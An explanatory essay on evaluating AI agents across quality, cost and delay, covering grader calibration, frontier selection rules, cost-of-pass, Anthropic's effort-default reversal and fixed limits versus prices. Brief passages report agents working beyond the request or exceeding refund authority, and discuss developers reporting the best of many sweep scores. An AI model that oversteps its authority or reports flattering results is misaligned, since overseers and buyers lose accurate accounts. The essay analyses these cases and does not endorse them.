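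The votes can't give an exchange rate in dollars, because Fradkin and colleagues had no data on cost or delay. Even when delays vary, votes may not show that waiting puts people off. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a similar site run by the French government, where busy servers sometimes slowed the answers. The study detected no effect of delay on the votes. But when the wait doubled, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%.

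Presentation had a much larger effect on the votes. A stored answer won 29% of the votes that picked a winner when the site showed it all at once, and 57% when the same text appeared gradually, as chatbot answers normally do. An evaluator should therefore present both results in the same way and show the waiting time as a number. It would also be worth having some participants actually wait, because reading "four minutes" is different from waiting that long.

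People seem to dislike delay in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters that replied after different delays. Of these people, 57% liked the fastest replies, at 1.5 seconds, most, and 61% liked the slowest, at 6.5 seconds, least. However, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that a modest delay can make an answer seem better, while a very long one may make it seem worse. A penalty per second of delay measured in one setting may therefore not apply in another.

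People also tend to be more generous with imaginary money than with their own. *PRISM-X* (2026) used real money. It asked participants for the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Participants who had bid at least what that service cost to provide bought it at that cost. The bid decided whether they bought the subscription but not its price, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. An evaluator could do something similar by carrying out one of each participant's choices and taking its cost from a bonus payment.

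We can check people's answers against the cost of mistakes. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) puts a dollar value on each error and each delay instead of asking people about trade-offs. If quality is the success rate in percent and a failed task costs M dollars, one point is worth M/100 dollars, so the exchange rate is 100/M points per dollar. A rate of 8 implies that a failure costs $12.50. If a failed refund actually costs the company $50 in staff time, the people who made the choices were probably too reluctant to spend.

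### Calibrating a model grader on the pairs

Once people have labelled a few hundred pairs, an evaluator can use them to teach an AI grader the same trade-off. The evaluator puts some pairs in the grader's prompt as examples and uses the rest to test whether it learned from them. The examples should include cases where people chose the better result despite the extra effort and cases where they chose the result that took less effort. Otherwise the grader may learn to prefer one kind of result.

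Without such calibration, the exchange rate depends heavily on which model does the grading. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels that differed in price, review score and other features. Five mostly picked whichever hotel came first. Among the 20 with reliable estimates, the amount a model would pay per night for one more review point ranged from $68 to $1,071. It varied even within a single family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $500 for its smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano. An evaluator who switches to a cheaper version of the same grader could therefore change the exchange rate without noticing.

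Examples can change the rate at which a model trades cost against benefit. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that models acting as travel assistants were willing to pay more after seeing a user's expensive past choices, and less after seeing cheap ones. But small changes to the prompt can matter too. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports a case where changing a single space reversed a model's decision about whether a payment was worth an inconvenience. The evaluator should therefore test several wordings and show every pair in both orders.

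A grader can agree with people on most test pairs and still have the wrong rate. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs have an obvious winner and the grader gets all of them right. In the other 20, it always picks the result that took more effort, while people picked the one that took less effort 14 times. The grader agrees with people on 86% of the pairs, but it is wrong on most of those that involve a real trade-off. Fitting the choice model to the grader's decisions would show this, because the grader's b/a would be much lower than people's.

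Perfect agreement isn't possible either. If people prefer R to T 68% of the time, a grader that always picks R agrees with 68% of individual choices on that pair, and no grader that sees only the pair can be expected to do better.

It's often simpler to have the grader score only quality, as in the previous section, and have a program subtract the cost at the rate estimated from people's choices. The evaluator can then change the rate without recalibrating the grader. A grader that compares whole results is more useful when a quality score leaves out something people care about.

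### When people disagree or tasks differ

An average rate may not match any user's own rate. Suppose half of an agent's users have a rate of 1 point per dollar and the other half have a rate of 60. The first half would choose T and the second half P, but an evaluator using the average rate of 30.5 would choose R. After subtracting cost, R is only 0.8 points worse than T for the first half, but 12 points worse than P for the second.

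An evaluator should repeat a few pairs later in the session before concluding that people disagree. If people often answer the same pair differently the second time, some of the apparent disagreement is noise. If the differences are real, a *mixed logit* model lets the coefficients vary from person to person, and a *latent class* model sorts people into groups with similar preferences. Most of the experiments Zhang and colleagues reviewed looked for such differences, usually with one of these two models.

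Fradkin and colleagues estimate that for 53% of Arena users, the best model is different from the one that best suits the average user. In simulations, using 40 of a user's choices achieved 58% of the possible gain from knowing that user's tastes. These figures may be too high because the study did not follow individual voters over time, so some apparent differences between people may reflect changes in what the same person wants from day to day.

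Rates also vary with the task. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. The simplest solution is to estimate a separate rate for each broad kind of task, such as quick lookups, routine reports and decisions with serious consequences. Asking people directly how much each kind of task matters is a weaker substitute. In *LifeVal* (2026), the amounts people said they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks only moderately matched outside measures such as household spending and wages (R² of about 0.4).

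Applying a preference from one kind of task to all of them can do harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models respond when given a note that the user likes short answers. With the note, the share of facts critical to the user's decision that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included fell from 88% to 70%, while GPT-6 Luna's share fell only from 97% to 94%. Both models cut optional details more heavily than critical ones, but a user who wanted short answers to simple questions would probably not have agreed to lose critical facts.

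## How is one point on the frontier chosen?

Finding the frontier rules out bad options but can leave several to choose from. In the five-configuration example, an evaluator can discard S but still has to pick one of P, Q, R and T. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) therefore first finds the frontier and then ranks the remaining models with a *utility function*, a formula that uses weights to combine accuracy, cost and delay into one number. The weights, which aren't needed to find the frontier, have to reflect what the people paying for the model care about.

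### Five common rules

The table applies five rules to the example, each with an invented setting.

| Rule | What the evaluator must supply | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at a fixed cost | A cost | $0.60 per task | Q |
| Lowest cost at a fixed score | A score | 60 | P |
| Score where returns flatten | The smallest gain that still counts | 5 points per dollar | R |
| Quality floor, then the cheapest option | The lowest acceptable score | 91 | T |
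| Score adjusted for cost | An exchange rate | 8 points per dollar | R |

Every configuration on the frontier wins under at least one rule, so the measurements alone don't settle the choice.

Most published evaluations report each agent's score at one fixed cost. That score is a complete summary only if the agents' scores have levelled off by that point. Suppose one agent scores 60 at $0.10 and 65 at $1, while another scores 40 at $0.10 and 80 at $1. Which agent ranks first depends on the cost the evaluator chose. Some evaluators deliberately set a low cost because, with more to spend, every agent would pass nearly every task and the test could no longer distinguish them. But that cost may be far from what a buyer would spend.

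The cost at a fixed score is useful for tracking how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper. But an agent that never reaches the target score has no finite cost, and scoring above the target earns no credit. With a target of 60, R's extra 30 points make no difference.

Reporting the score where returns flatten is meant to show the best an agent can do at any reasonable expense. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as flat, and that threshold is an exchange rate between points and dollars. The rule can also stop too early if the curve is uneven. Going from P to Q adds 25 points per extra dollar, and going from Q to R adds about 67. An evaluator who stops at the first step worth less than 30 points per dollar would stay at P, even though going straight from P to R adds about 43 points per dollar.

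A quality floor uses the same calculation as the cost at a fixed score, but the purpose is to choose a configuration rather than compare prices. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) searches for instructions that make an agent's code short and cheap to produce while keeping the average share of correct programs above a threshold. But an average can hide poor results on hard tasks. If four tasks in five are easy, an agent that solves all the easy ones and half the hard ones averages 90%. Raising a floor can also be expensive. Moving it from 90 to 91 changes the choice from R to T and adds $1.20 to every task.

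### When the test can't separate the options

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studied how a team on a budget could choose an agent from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results. On seven benchmarks, it compared each run on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 cases, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. On a software repair benchmark, the most accurate run cost $170.78 for 48 tasks. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

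One rule is to choose the cheapest run that isn't significantly worse than the best. This rule favours cheap agents most when the test is weakest, because a small test finds few significant differences. On two of the seven benchmarks, no pair of runs differed significantly, so the rule would pick the cheapest run however few tasks it solved.

A team can instead work from the best estimate. The more expensive repair run cost $136.62 more and solved seven more tasks, or about $19.50 for each extra repair. If each repair saves the team $100, the more expensive run is still the better choice on this estimate, although its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated because it was the highest scorer of 34.

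Mistakes in the cost figures can matter as much as noise in the scores. The leaderboard listed a cost of $489.29 for one run, while Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the run's token records. The difference came from how cached input was counted.

A team can choose without testing every option in full. In *successive halving*, the team gives each candidate the same budget for test tasks, drops the less accurate half and repeats with the rest. On the repair benchmark, Srinivasan and Menzies set a target of choosing, 80% of the time, an affordable run that was not significantly worse than the best affordable one. Successive halving reached that target for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. Its advantage shrank when the team didn't know each task's cost in advance, or when it wanted the single best run.

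### Utility and indifference curves

An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations of quality and cost that someone values equally. If utility is quality − λ × cost, the curves are parallel straight lines. At the previous section's rate of 8 points per dollar, R is worth as much as a free result that scores 83.6. It is also worth as much as $10.45 in cash with no result, because 83.6/8 = 10.45.

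Indifference curves can also bend. Someone with little money may need a larger improvement to justify each extra dollar, because each is harder to spare than the last. Q can then be the best choice, although it isn't at any constant price. For example, if the penalty is 60 times the cube of the cost in dollars, P scores 59.9, Q scores 62.5 and R scores 59.3.

When each task simply passes or fails, the evaluator can work from the price of a failure instead. The full formula from Zellinger and Thomson has four terms for each task:

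total cost = model cost + price of delay × waiting time + price of error × chance of error + price of abstention × chance of giving no answer.

If quality is a success rate, and delay and abstention are left out, the two prices at which the best option changed in the earlier sweep correspond to failure costs of about $2.33 and $60. P is best below the lower cost, R between the two, and T above the higher one. Zellinger and Thomson recommend checking a range of prices this way, because the best model often stays the same across much of the range.

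The best choice of model can depend heavily on the cost of delay. In tests on difficult mathematics questions, when delay cost nothing, models that reason before answering were the better choice once an error cost more than one cent. When delay cost $10 a minute, an error had to cost $10 before these slower models were worth using.

Pricing an error requires deciding whose losses count. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of about $500,000 and, in effect, one claim for every 1,500 errors, which gives $333 per error. This figure is the doctor's legal cost and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it would underinvest in accuracy.

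When an agent can decline a task, the choice depends partly on how much declining costs. For example, one agent might get 90 of 100 tasks right and 10 wrong, while another gets 85 right, gets one wrong and passes 14 to a person. If an error costs $50 and a handover costs $5, the first agent's errors cost $500, while the second agent's error and handovers cost $120. The second agent is the better choice despite its lower success rate, unless it costs at least $3.80 more per task to run.

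### Cost-of-pass and other ratios

Some evaluators avoid choosing an exchange rate by dividing cost by quality. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define their measure as

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that the attempt succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the ratio is the expected cost of a correct result. If quality is the success rate, cost-of-pass is $0.17 for P, $0.71 for Q, $0.89 for R and $2.17 for T. Choosing the lowest ratio therefore means choosing P, which fails 40% of the time.

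P is a sound choice if the operator can detect every failure at no cost and each new attempt has the same 60% chance of success. The operator can then keep retrying, and five attempts are enough about 99% of the time. A coding agent with a thorough set of tests may come close to meeting these conditions, but they don't hold when a failure means giving a customer a wrong answer about a refund.

Each attempt must be checked, which usually costs the operator money. If each check takes $2 of a person's working time, a correct result costs $2.10/0.60 = $3.50 with P and $2.80/0.90 = $3.11 with R. R is cheaper per correct result whenever a check costs more than $1.30. The check must also be available in real use. Jarmak recommends labelling a test "oracle-assisted" if the agent retries only because the evaluator knows that its first answer was wrong.

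Retries would not help at all if P's 60% meant that it always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. Erol and colleagues allow for this by calculating the ratio separately for each problem, which makes it infinite for a problem the model can't solve. They then let a human expert take any problem that the expert can solve more cheaply. If an expert charges $20 and the operator knows in advance which tasks each configuration will fail, the average cost per task is

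- P: 0.60 × $0.10 + 0.40 × $20 = $8.06
- R: 0.90 × $0.80 + 0.10 × $20 = $2.72
- T: 0.92 × $2.00 + 0.08 × $20 = $3.44

and R replaces P as the cheapest choice. Erol and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. For adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini cost about a twentieth as much as the reasoning model o3-mini. For problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the average cost with expert help was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini.

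Even when the ratio is correct, it is an average, and a buyer deciding whether to upgrade needs to know what the extra successes cost. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for four agent configurations on 300 tasks. The cheapest solved 65.67% at $0.102 per task, and the most accurate solved 76.67% at $0.520. Cost-of-pass is much lower for the cheapest, at $0.156 against $0.679. But the most accurate agent solved 33 more tasks for about $125 extra, or $3.80 each, which is well worth paying if a developer would otherwise spend an hour on each of those tasks.

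### Why the last few points can be worth the most

The rules so far mostly treat a one-point gain in success as equally valuable anywhere on the scale. That is reasonable when each success has the same value and each failure does the same limited harm, but it can be badly wrong when people need to rely on the agent.

Raising an agent's success rate from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, because an agent that never fails needs no supervision. If each failure costs $10 and each check costs $2, each improvement saves $50 in failures per 100 tasks, but reaching 100% also saves $200 in checks.

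Long jobs have a similar effect. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, raising each step's success rate from 40% to 45% raises the chance of finishing from 0.01% to 0.03%, while raising each step's rate from 95% to 100% raises the chance of finishing from 60% to 100%.

An evaluator can reflect this by scoring reliability as

−log₁₀(1 − success rate),

which counts the "nines". A success rate of 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. On this scale, every tenfold cut in failures is worth the same. The move from 40% to 45% adds about 0.04, while the move from 95% to 99% adds 0.7. The scale suits tasks that an agent performs very often, but it would be a poor choice for a search in which one success is enough, such as finding a single way to speed up a program.

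The formula gives a perfect agent an infinite score, but no finite test can show that an agent is perfect. Even 300 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take ten million ordinary trials. Its method needs far fewer because it samples the kinds of input that cause failures more heavily and then corrects for that bias. Among models with over 99.9% accuracy, it found failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. Those models would appear to have the same score on an ordinary plot of quality against cost.

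### Anthropic's change of default effort

A developer can choose the wrong point even after careful measurement. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic said its tests showed that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. Medium also avoided the occasional very long waits and made usage allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

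Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users. He said a message in the program had announced the change and let people opt out. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), he told users they could change the setting at any time. But one user replied on Hacker News that they had noticed the new default only after the quality of the work collapsed, and that repairing the damage took about a day. Even if medium effort had saved that person a minute on each of 200 requests, it would have saved less than half of the time they lost.

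Anthropic returned the default to high on April 7 and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather have higher quality by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic had measured the loss of quality and the gain in speed, but misjudged how much quality its users would give up for that speed. The tests may also have understated the loss. Anthropic published no figures, and a slight drop on average could include a large one on the hardest work.

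The default doesn't explain every complaint from that spring. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) describes an analysis, apparently by a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, which found that Claude had begun editing code after reading less of it than before. The shift started in late February, before the new default. Cherny replied that the analyst had probably misread some of the data, because a separate change had hidden the model's reasoning from users. Nolan also quotes a Microsoft researcher who found the work "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort.

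Many users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power, but Anthropic denied this. Whatever happened in this case, defaults are a problem because the user and the provider can have different exchange rates between efficiency and quality for the same task. Someone on a fixed monthly subscription doesn't pay for each extra token, while the provider does.

### Letting users choose

Some products let each user choose the point. Claude Code offers up to five effort levels on most current models, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for paying users and a "Think" button for everyone else. Users know things that an evaluator doesn't, such as whether they need a rough sketch or a finished program.

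Users may not know what each effort level does, though. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that effort affects how many files the agent reads, how much it checks and how far it gets before consulting the user. At low effort, the agent is more likely to ask for information than to look for it, so some of the token savings require more of the user's time. The setting doesn't cap token use. The guide advises people to treat effort as a general preference and not to adjust it for every task.

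Users can judge from the results whether the effort setting is too low or too high. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* lists missed instructions and unfinished work as signs of too little effort. Signs of too much include longer answers that are no better, work beyond the request, and abandoning a correct answer after further reasoning.

After the complaints in March, Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users kept the default, medium effort. Some may have been satisfied with it, but others may have missed the notices or not known what effort meant, so we can't conclude that most of them preferred medium. Nolan also reports that certain paying users of Anthropic's desktop products couldn't change the default.

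Defaults can change behaviour substantially. In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) noted how few people had been choosing the slower models themselves.

But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users about four months later, saying that they preferred the standard chat to more reasoning. A person familiar with the decision said that long waits had reduced the number of daily users. The router was also expensive to run, which gave OpenAI a reason to remove it regardless of what users preferred. Still, someone asking a casual question and a programmer changing a large code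 base plausibly want opposite defaults.

A provider can set different defaults for different groups. In April, Cherny said that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for its Teams and Enterprise customers. Companies can also choose a default for their own staff. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says that an administrator can set the starting effort level for new chats and users can still change it within a chat.

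Defaults need another look whenever the model changes, because the frontier moves and level names change meaning. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level below Opus 5's default, and that levels with the same name are not equivalent across models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well as Opus 5 at high on coding and office work, so users who upgrade should lose little or no quality at the new default. This comparison doesn't show whether medium is the best level for Opus 5.5, which depends on how much better it does at high and whether its users think the improvement is worth the wait.

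## When is a fixed limit the better choice?

A fixed limit makes sense when it reflects a real threshold. If a company has authorised refunds of up to $200, an agent that refunds $250 has exceeded its authority, however well it treated the customer. A briefing for a ten o'clock meeting is of little use at eleven. Some of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested booked flights with the wrong credit card, an error that using fewer tokens can't offset.

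A model's *context window*, the most text it can take in at once, is another real threshold, but it applies to each request, not the whole run. Agents can work through millions of tokens in one run by summarizing their earlier steps, as they did in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, though each summary loses some detail.

Limits have practical advantages even where no threshold exists. A program can check a limit in one line of code, and anyone can understand it. A limit also makes the maximum bill predictable. For example, a thousand runs with a limit of $2 each can't cost much more than $2,000.

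### Stopping runaway runs

Agents are poor at recognizing when a run will fail, and a fixed limit stops the run even if they don't. On runs that went on to fail, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run once the model labeled it impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

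A limit that is too low can do much more damage. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent four times on each of 136 short program-repair tasks. With no limit except a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, the agent repaired the program in 73.5% of runs and used an average of 10,088 tokens. With a limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, it succeeded in 53.5% of runs and used an average of 630 tokens. Tokens per successful repair still fell by a factor of about 12.

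Much of that saving came from runs that were going to fail anyway. A quarter of the runs without the low limit ran until they hit the safety ceiling, and they account for most of the average of 10,088. But the low limit also stopped many runs that would have succeeded. Removing it uses about 47,000 more tokens for each extra repair, which is less than 5 cents at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. Almost any company would pay that for a working program, even though the limit looks very successful when measured by tokens per repair.

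Telling the agent about the limit didn't help. It succeeded in 57.9% of runs when the prompt stated the limit and 60.7% when the prompt contained an unrelated sentence of similar length, a difference that could be chance. The tasks were short and the agent used a fairly small open model, so other agents may make better use of the information. Still, if a limit is meant only to stop runaway runs, the software can probably enforce it without telling the agent.

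### Weitzman: when a limit beats a price

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares two ways for a central authority to control something such as air pollution. The authority can order a fixed amount, or set a price and let each producer decide the amount. If it knows all the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result. If it is unsure of the producers' costs, an order fixes the amount but may be far too expensive, while a price controls the cost of the last unit but leaves the amount uncertain.

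Weitzman's main result, in simplified notation, is

advantage of the price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

Here c is how fast the cost of one more unit rises, b is how fast the benefit of one more unit falls, and σ² measures the authority's uncertainty about costs. The limit is better when b is greater than c, that is, when missing the right amount does more harm than paying too much or too little to reach it. More uncertainty about costs enlarges the advantage of whichever method is better.

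One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The authority should order that number rather than offer a price, because too few flights would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, even though a price might attract the cheapest aircraft.

When an agent makes fewer tool calls, it loses some quality but avoids some harm. Suppose each further call on a task is worth 1 cent less than the one before. The tenth call is worth 8 cents on half of the tasks and 12 cents on the other half, but the evaluator can't tell which tasks are which. With a limit of ten, the agent makes ten calls on every task, while with a price of 10 cents per call, it makes eight on the first kind and twelve on the second.

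If every call costs 10 cents, the price is better than the limit by an average of 2 cents per task. Suppose instead that the calls strain a shared database. The tenth call does 10 cents of harm, and each call around that point does 4 cents more harm than the one before. The limit is then better by an average of 6 cents per task. Most of the difference comes from the second kind of task, where the price allows two extra calls that are worth 21 cents and do 32 cents of harm.

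Providers bill for tokens at a constant rate, so b is close to zero for an ordinary token bill. Under Weitzman's formula, a price is then better than a limit. A limit is better under the formula when an agent is near a deadline or close to overloading a system that others use.

Weitzman gives other reasons that can favour either a price or a limit. The case for a limit is stronger when the authority can't predict how producers will respond to a price. This seems relevant to agents, since the models Lin and colleagues tested underestimated the remaining cost of a run more often than they overestimated it, in all 20 combinations of model and environment. A limit is also more practical when a pass/fail check is easy but measuring the exact amount is hard. For example, it is easier to establish that an agent disclosed private data than to measure how much harm the disclosure did.

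The case for using a price instead of a fixed limit is stronger when many independent tasks contribute to one total. Suppose a company handles 400 tasks a month that cost $1 each on average, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The monthly total then has a standard deviation of only $10. If the company has a firm monthly budget of $430, it can let the cost of individual tasks vary a lot, as the easy and hard tasks in the second section required, and will hardly ever exceed the budget.

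### Kaplow: when a rule is worth writing

A speed limit is a rule, while "drive at a safe speed" is what lawyers call a *standard*, whose exact meaning is decided only when someone applies it to a case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to interpret them before they act and judges have to interpret them afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

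Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and resemble one another. Suppose a rule takes 20 hours to write and one minute to apply, while a standard takes one hour to write and ten minutes to apply. The rule saves nine minutes per case, so it saves time overall from the 127th case onward. An evaluator who tests an agent on 500 similar refund requests would make up the extra writing time in a single round of testing.

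A program can apply a rule such as "at most ten turns" at almost no cost, while a standard such as "don't waste the customer's time" needs a capable grader and an agent with enough judgement to follow it. The need for judgement may be why Anthropic kept detailed instructions for its older models.

But Kaplow assumes that whoever writes a rule has worked to find a good one, and an evaluator who picks a round number has skipped that work. Kaplow also treats whether a law is a rule or a standard as a separate question from how complex it is, so separate limits for different kinds of task, like the four and twelve calls in the second section, are still rules.

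### Using a limit to keep scores apart

A low fixed limit can separate agents that would otherwise pass nearly every task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* deliberately limits each cybersecurity task to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the models succeed so often that researchers can't calculate their time horizons. Using the same limit also lets the researchers compare new models with old ones.

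AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. The limit also makes the score measure token efficiency as well as capability. It may not work for long, because Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI is developing harder tests and already allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks.

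### What a sweep costs

The most obvious objection to measuring a whole curve is the expense. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that a single evaluation would cost about $20,000, and few teams could afford to repeat that at five settings.

That figure is exceptional, though. The average evaluation on the same benchmark cost a little over $450, and on the cheapest of the nine benchmarks it cost $13. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 per model.

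Three or four well-spaced limits are often enough to show whether a curve is still rising. Nabi and colleagues set limits at one, two and four times the cost of a typical first attempt. If every run uses its whole budget, testing all three costs only 75% more than testing the highest alone, because the lower two cost a half and a quarter as much. An evaluator can keep adding lower limits, each half the previous one, and the total will stay under twice the cost of the highest.

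An evaluator may not need separate runs at lower budgets, because they can work out those results from the logs of long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did. The table shows this for five invented runs with a limit of 30 million tokens. Four succeed and stop after 4, 5, 6 and 20 million tokens, and the fifth never succeeds.

| Budget per run (tokens) | Successful runs | Tokens used by all five runs | Tokens per success |
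|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | 10 million | – |
| 5 million | 2 | 24 million | 12 million |
| 10 million | 3 | 35 million | 11.7 million |
| 20 million | 4 | 55 million | 13.8 million |
| 30 million | 4 | 65 million | 16.3 million |

The values in the last column fall and then rise. AISI found the same pattern in its cybersecurity tests and suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That is a sensible starting point, but like the lowest cost-of-pass, it isn't always the best choice. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 million tokens here yields one more success for 20 million tokens.

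*TokenCast* (2026) used recorded runs in a similar way to compare seven budgets. Raising the budget so that 60% of the runs finished instead of 30% increased average use from about 155,000 tokens per run to about 210,000, or 36%, although a finished run isn't necessarily correct. The same approach works for limits on attempts. *GainCtrl* (2026) plots quality against cost at each limit from 1 to 15 attempts, and a log of 15 attempts contains the results for all the smaller limits.

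Logs can't show what would have happened with a different model, prompt or effort setting. An agent may also work differently when it expects a smaller budget, so a few real runs at a low budget are a good check on conclusions drawn from logs.

Evaluators may also be able to avoid the highest-budget runs. AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, though it isn't yet clear how well this will work. On a benchmark like HealthBench, where every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, a fixed limit loses very little.

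### Comparisons, contracts and flattering results

A single score is easier to compare than a curve, especially when two agents' curves cross. An evaluator who needs a ranking can publish the curve with the score at a stated budget. A contract also needs definite terms, which the parties can take from the curve. For example, a supplier might promise to pass at least 85% of an agreed set of tasks at an average cost of no more than 80 cents. The cost limit is fixed, but both sides know from the curve what pass rate a higher or lower limit would have given.

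A sweep also gives a developer more results to choose from. Suppose an agent performs equally well at ten settings and each measured score has a standard error of three points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average, and a developer who reports only that score will mislead buyers. A fixed limit doesn't solve this by itself, because a developer can also pick the limit after seeing the results.

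Declaring the settings in advance solves the problem in both cases. Nabi and colleagues wrote down their main comparison, their statistical tests and the smallest difference they would consider important before collecting the main results. Their original rule for setting limits proved unworkable because the medium limit was too low for the agent to make even one call on 7 of 11 practice tasks in one set. They replaced the rule before seeing any main results and recorded the change in a dated log. Readers have to trust that log, because the team didn't deposit the plan with an outside registry. An evaluator who expects a dispute should deposit the plan with one.

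### Separating constraints from trade-offs

An evaluator can sort most requirements by asking two questions. Does something important outside the test change abruptly at the limit? Would a good enough result ever justify crossing it? If there is an abrupt change and no result would justify crossing the limit, the requirement is a true constraint, and an agent that breaks it should fail. If there is no abrupt change and a good enough result would justify crossing the limit, the requirement is a trade-off, and the evaluator should measure it and weigh it against quality. If both answers are yes, as with a late delivery that incurs a $50 penalty, the evaluator can add the penalty to the cost.

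The table applies these questions to six rules for a customer-service agent.

| Rule | Does something change abruptly? | Could a better result justify crossing it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show a customer someone else's data | Yes, any disclosure breaches that person's privacy | No | Constraint |
| Refund no more than $200 without a manager's approval | Yes, the agent's authority ends there | No, but the agent can ask for approval | Constraint |
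| Answer within 60 seconds, when the chat system disconnects | Yes, a later answer never arrives | No | Constraint |
| Make at most ten tool calls | No | Yes, if an eleventh call prevents a mistake | Trade-off |
| Keep replies under 100 words | No | Yes, if the customer needs more explanation | Trade-off |
| Stop any run that reaches $5 | No | Rarely, if a normal run costs 20 cents | Safety stop |

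Whether a rule is a trade-off or a constraint depends on the reason for it as much as on its wording. If the chat system never disconnects and customers merely dislike waiting, the 60-second rule is a trade-off. If replies go out as text messages and the phone network cuts off anything over the limit, the length rule is a constraint. There can also be a trade-off within a constraint's limit. For example, customers prefer an answer after 10 seconds to one after 50, even though both arrive in time.

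The agent has to respect the $200 limit until the company changes it, but setting the limit is a trade-off for the company. If managers approve 100 refunds a month between $200 and $250, and each approval takes $4 worth of their time, raising the limit to $250 would save $400 a month. The company can compare that saving with what it expects to lose through mistaken refunds.

The $5 stop doesn't fit either group. Nothing special happens at $5, but a price alone may not stop an agent that can't tell it is stuck. The evaluator can check that the stop almost never ends a run that would have succeeded by letting a sample of stopped runs continue. The 1,532-token limit in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues ended 253 of 544 runs. A limit that ends nearly half the runs involves a trade-off, so the evaluator should choose it from a measured curve.
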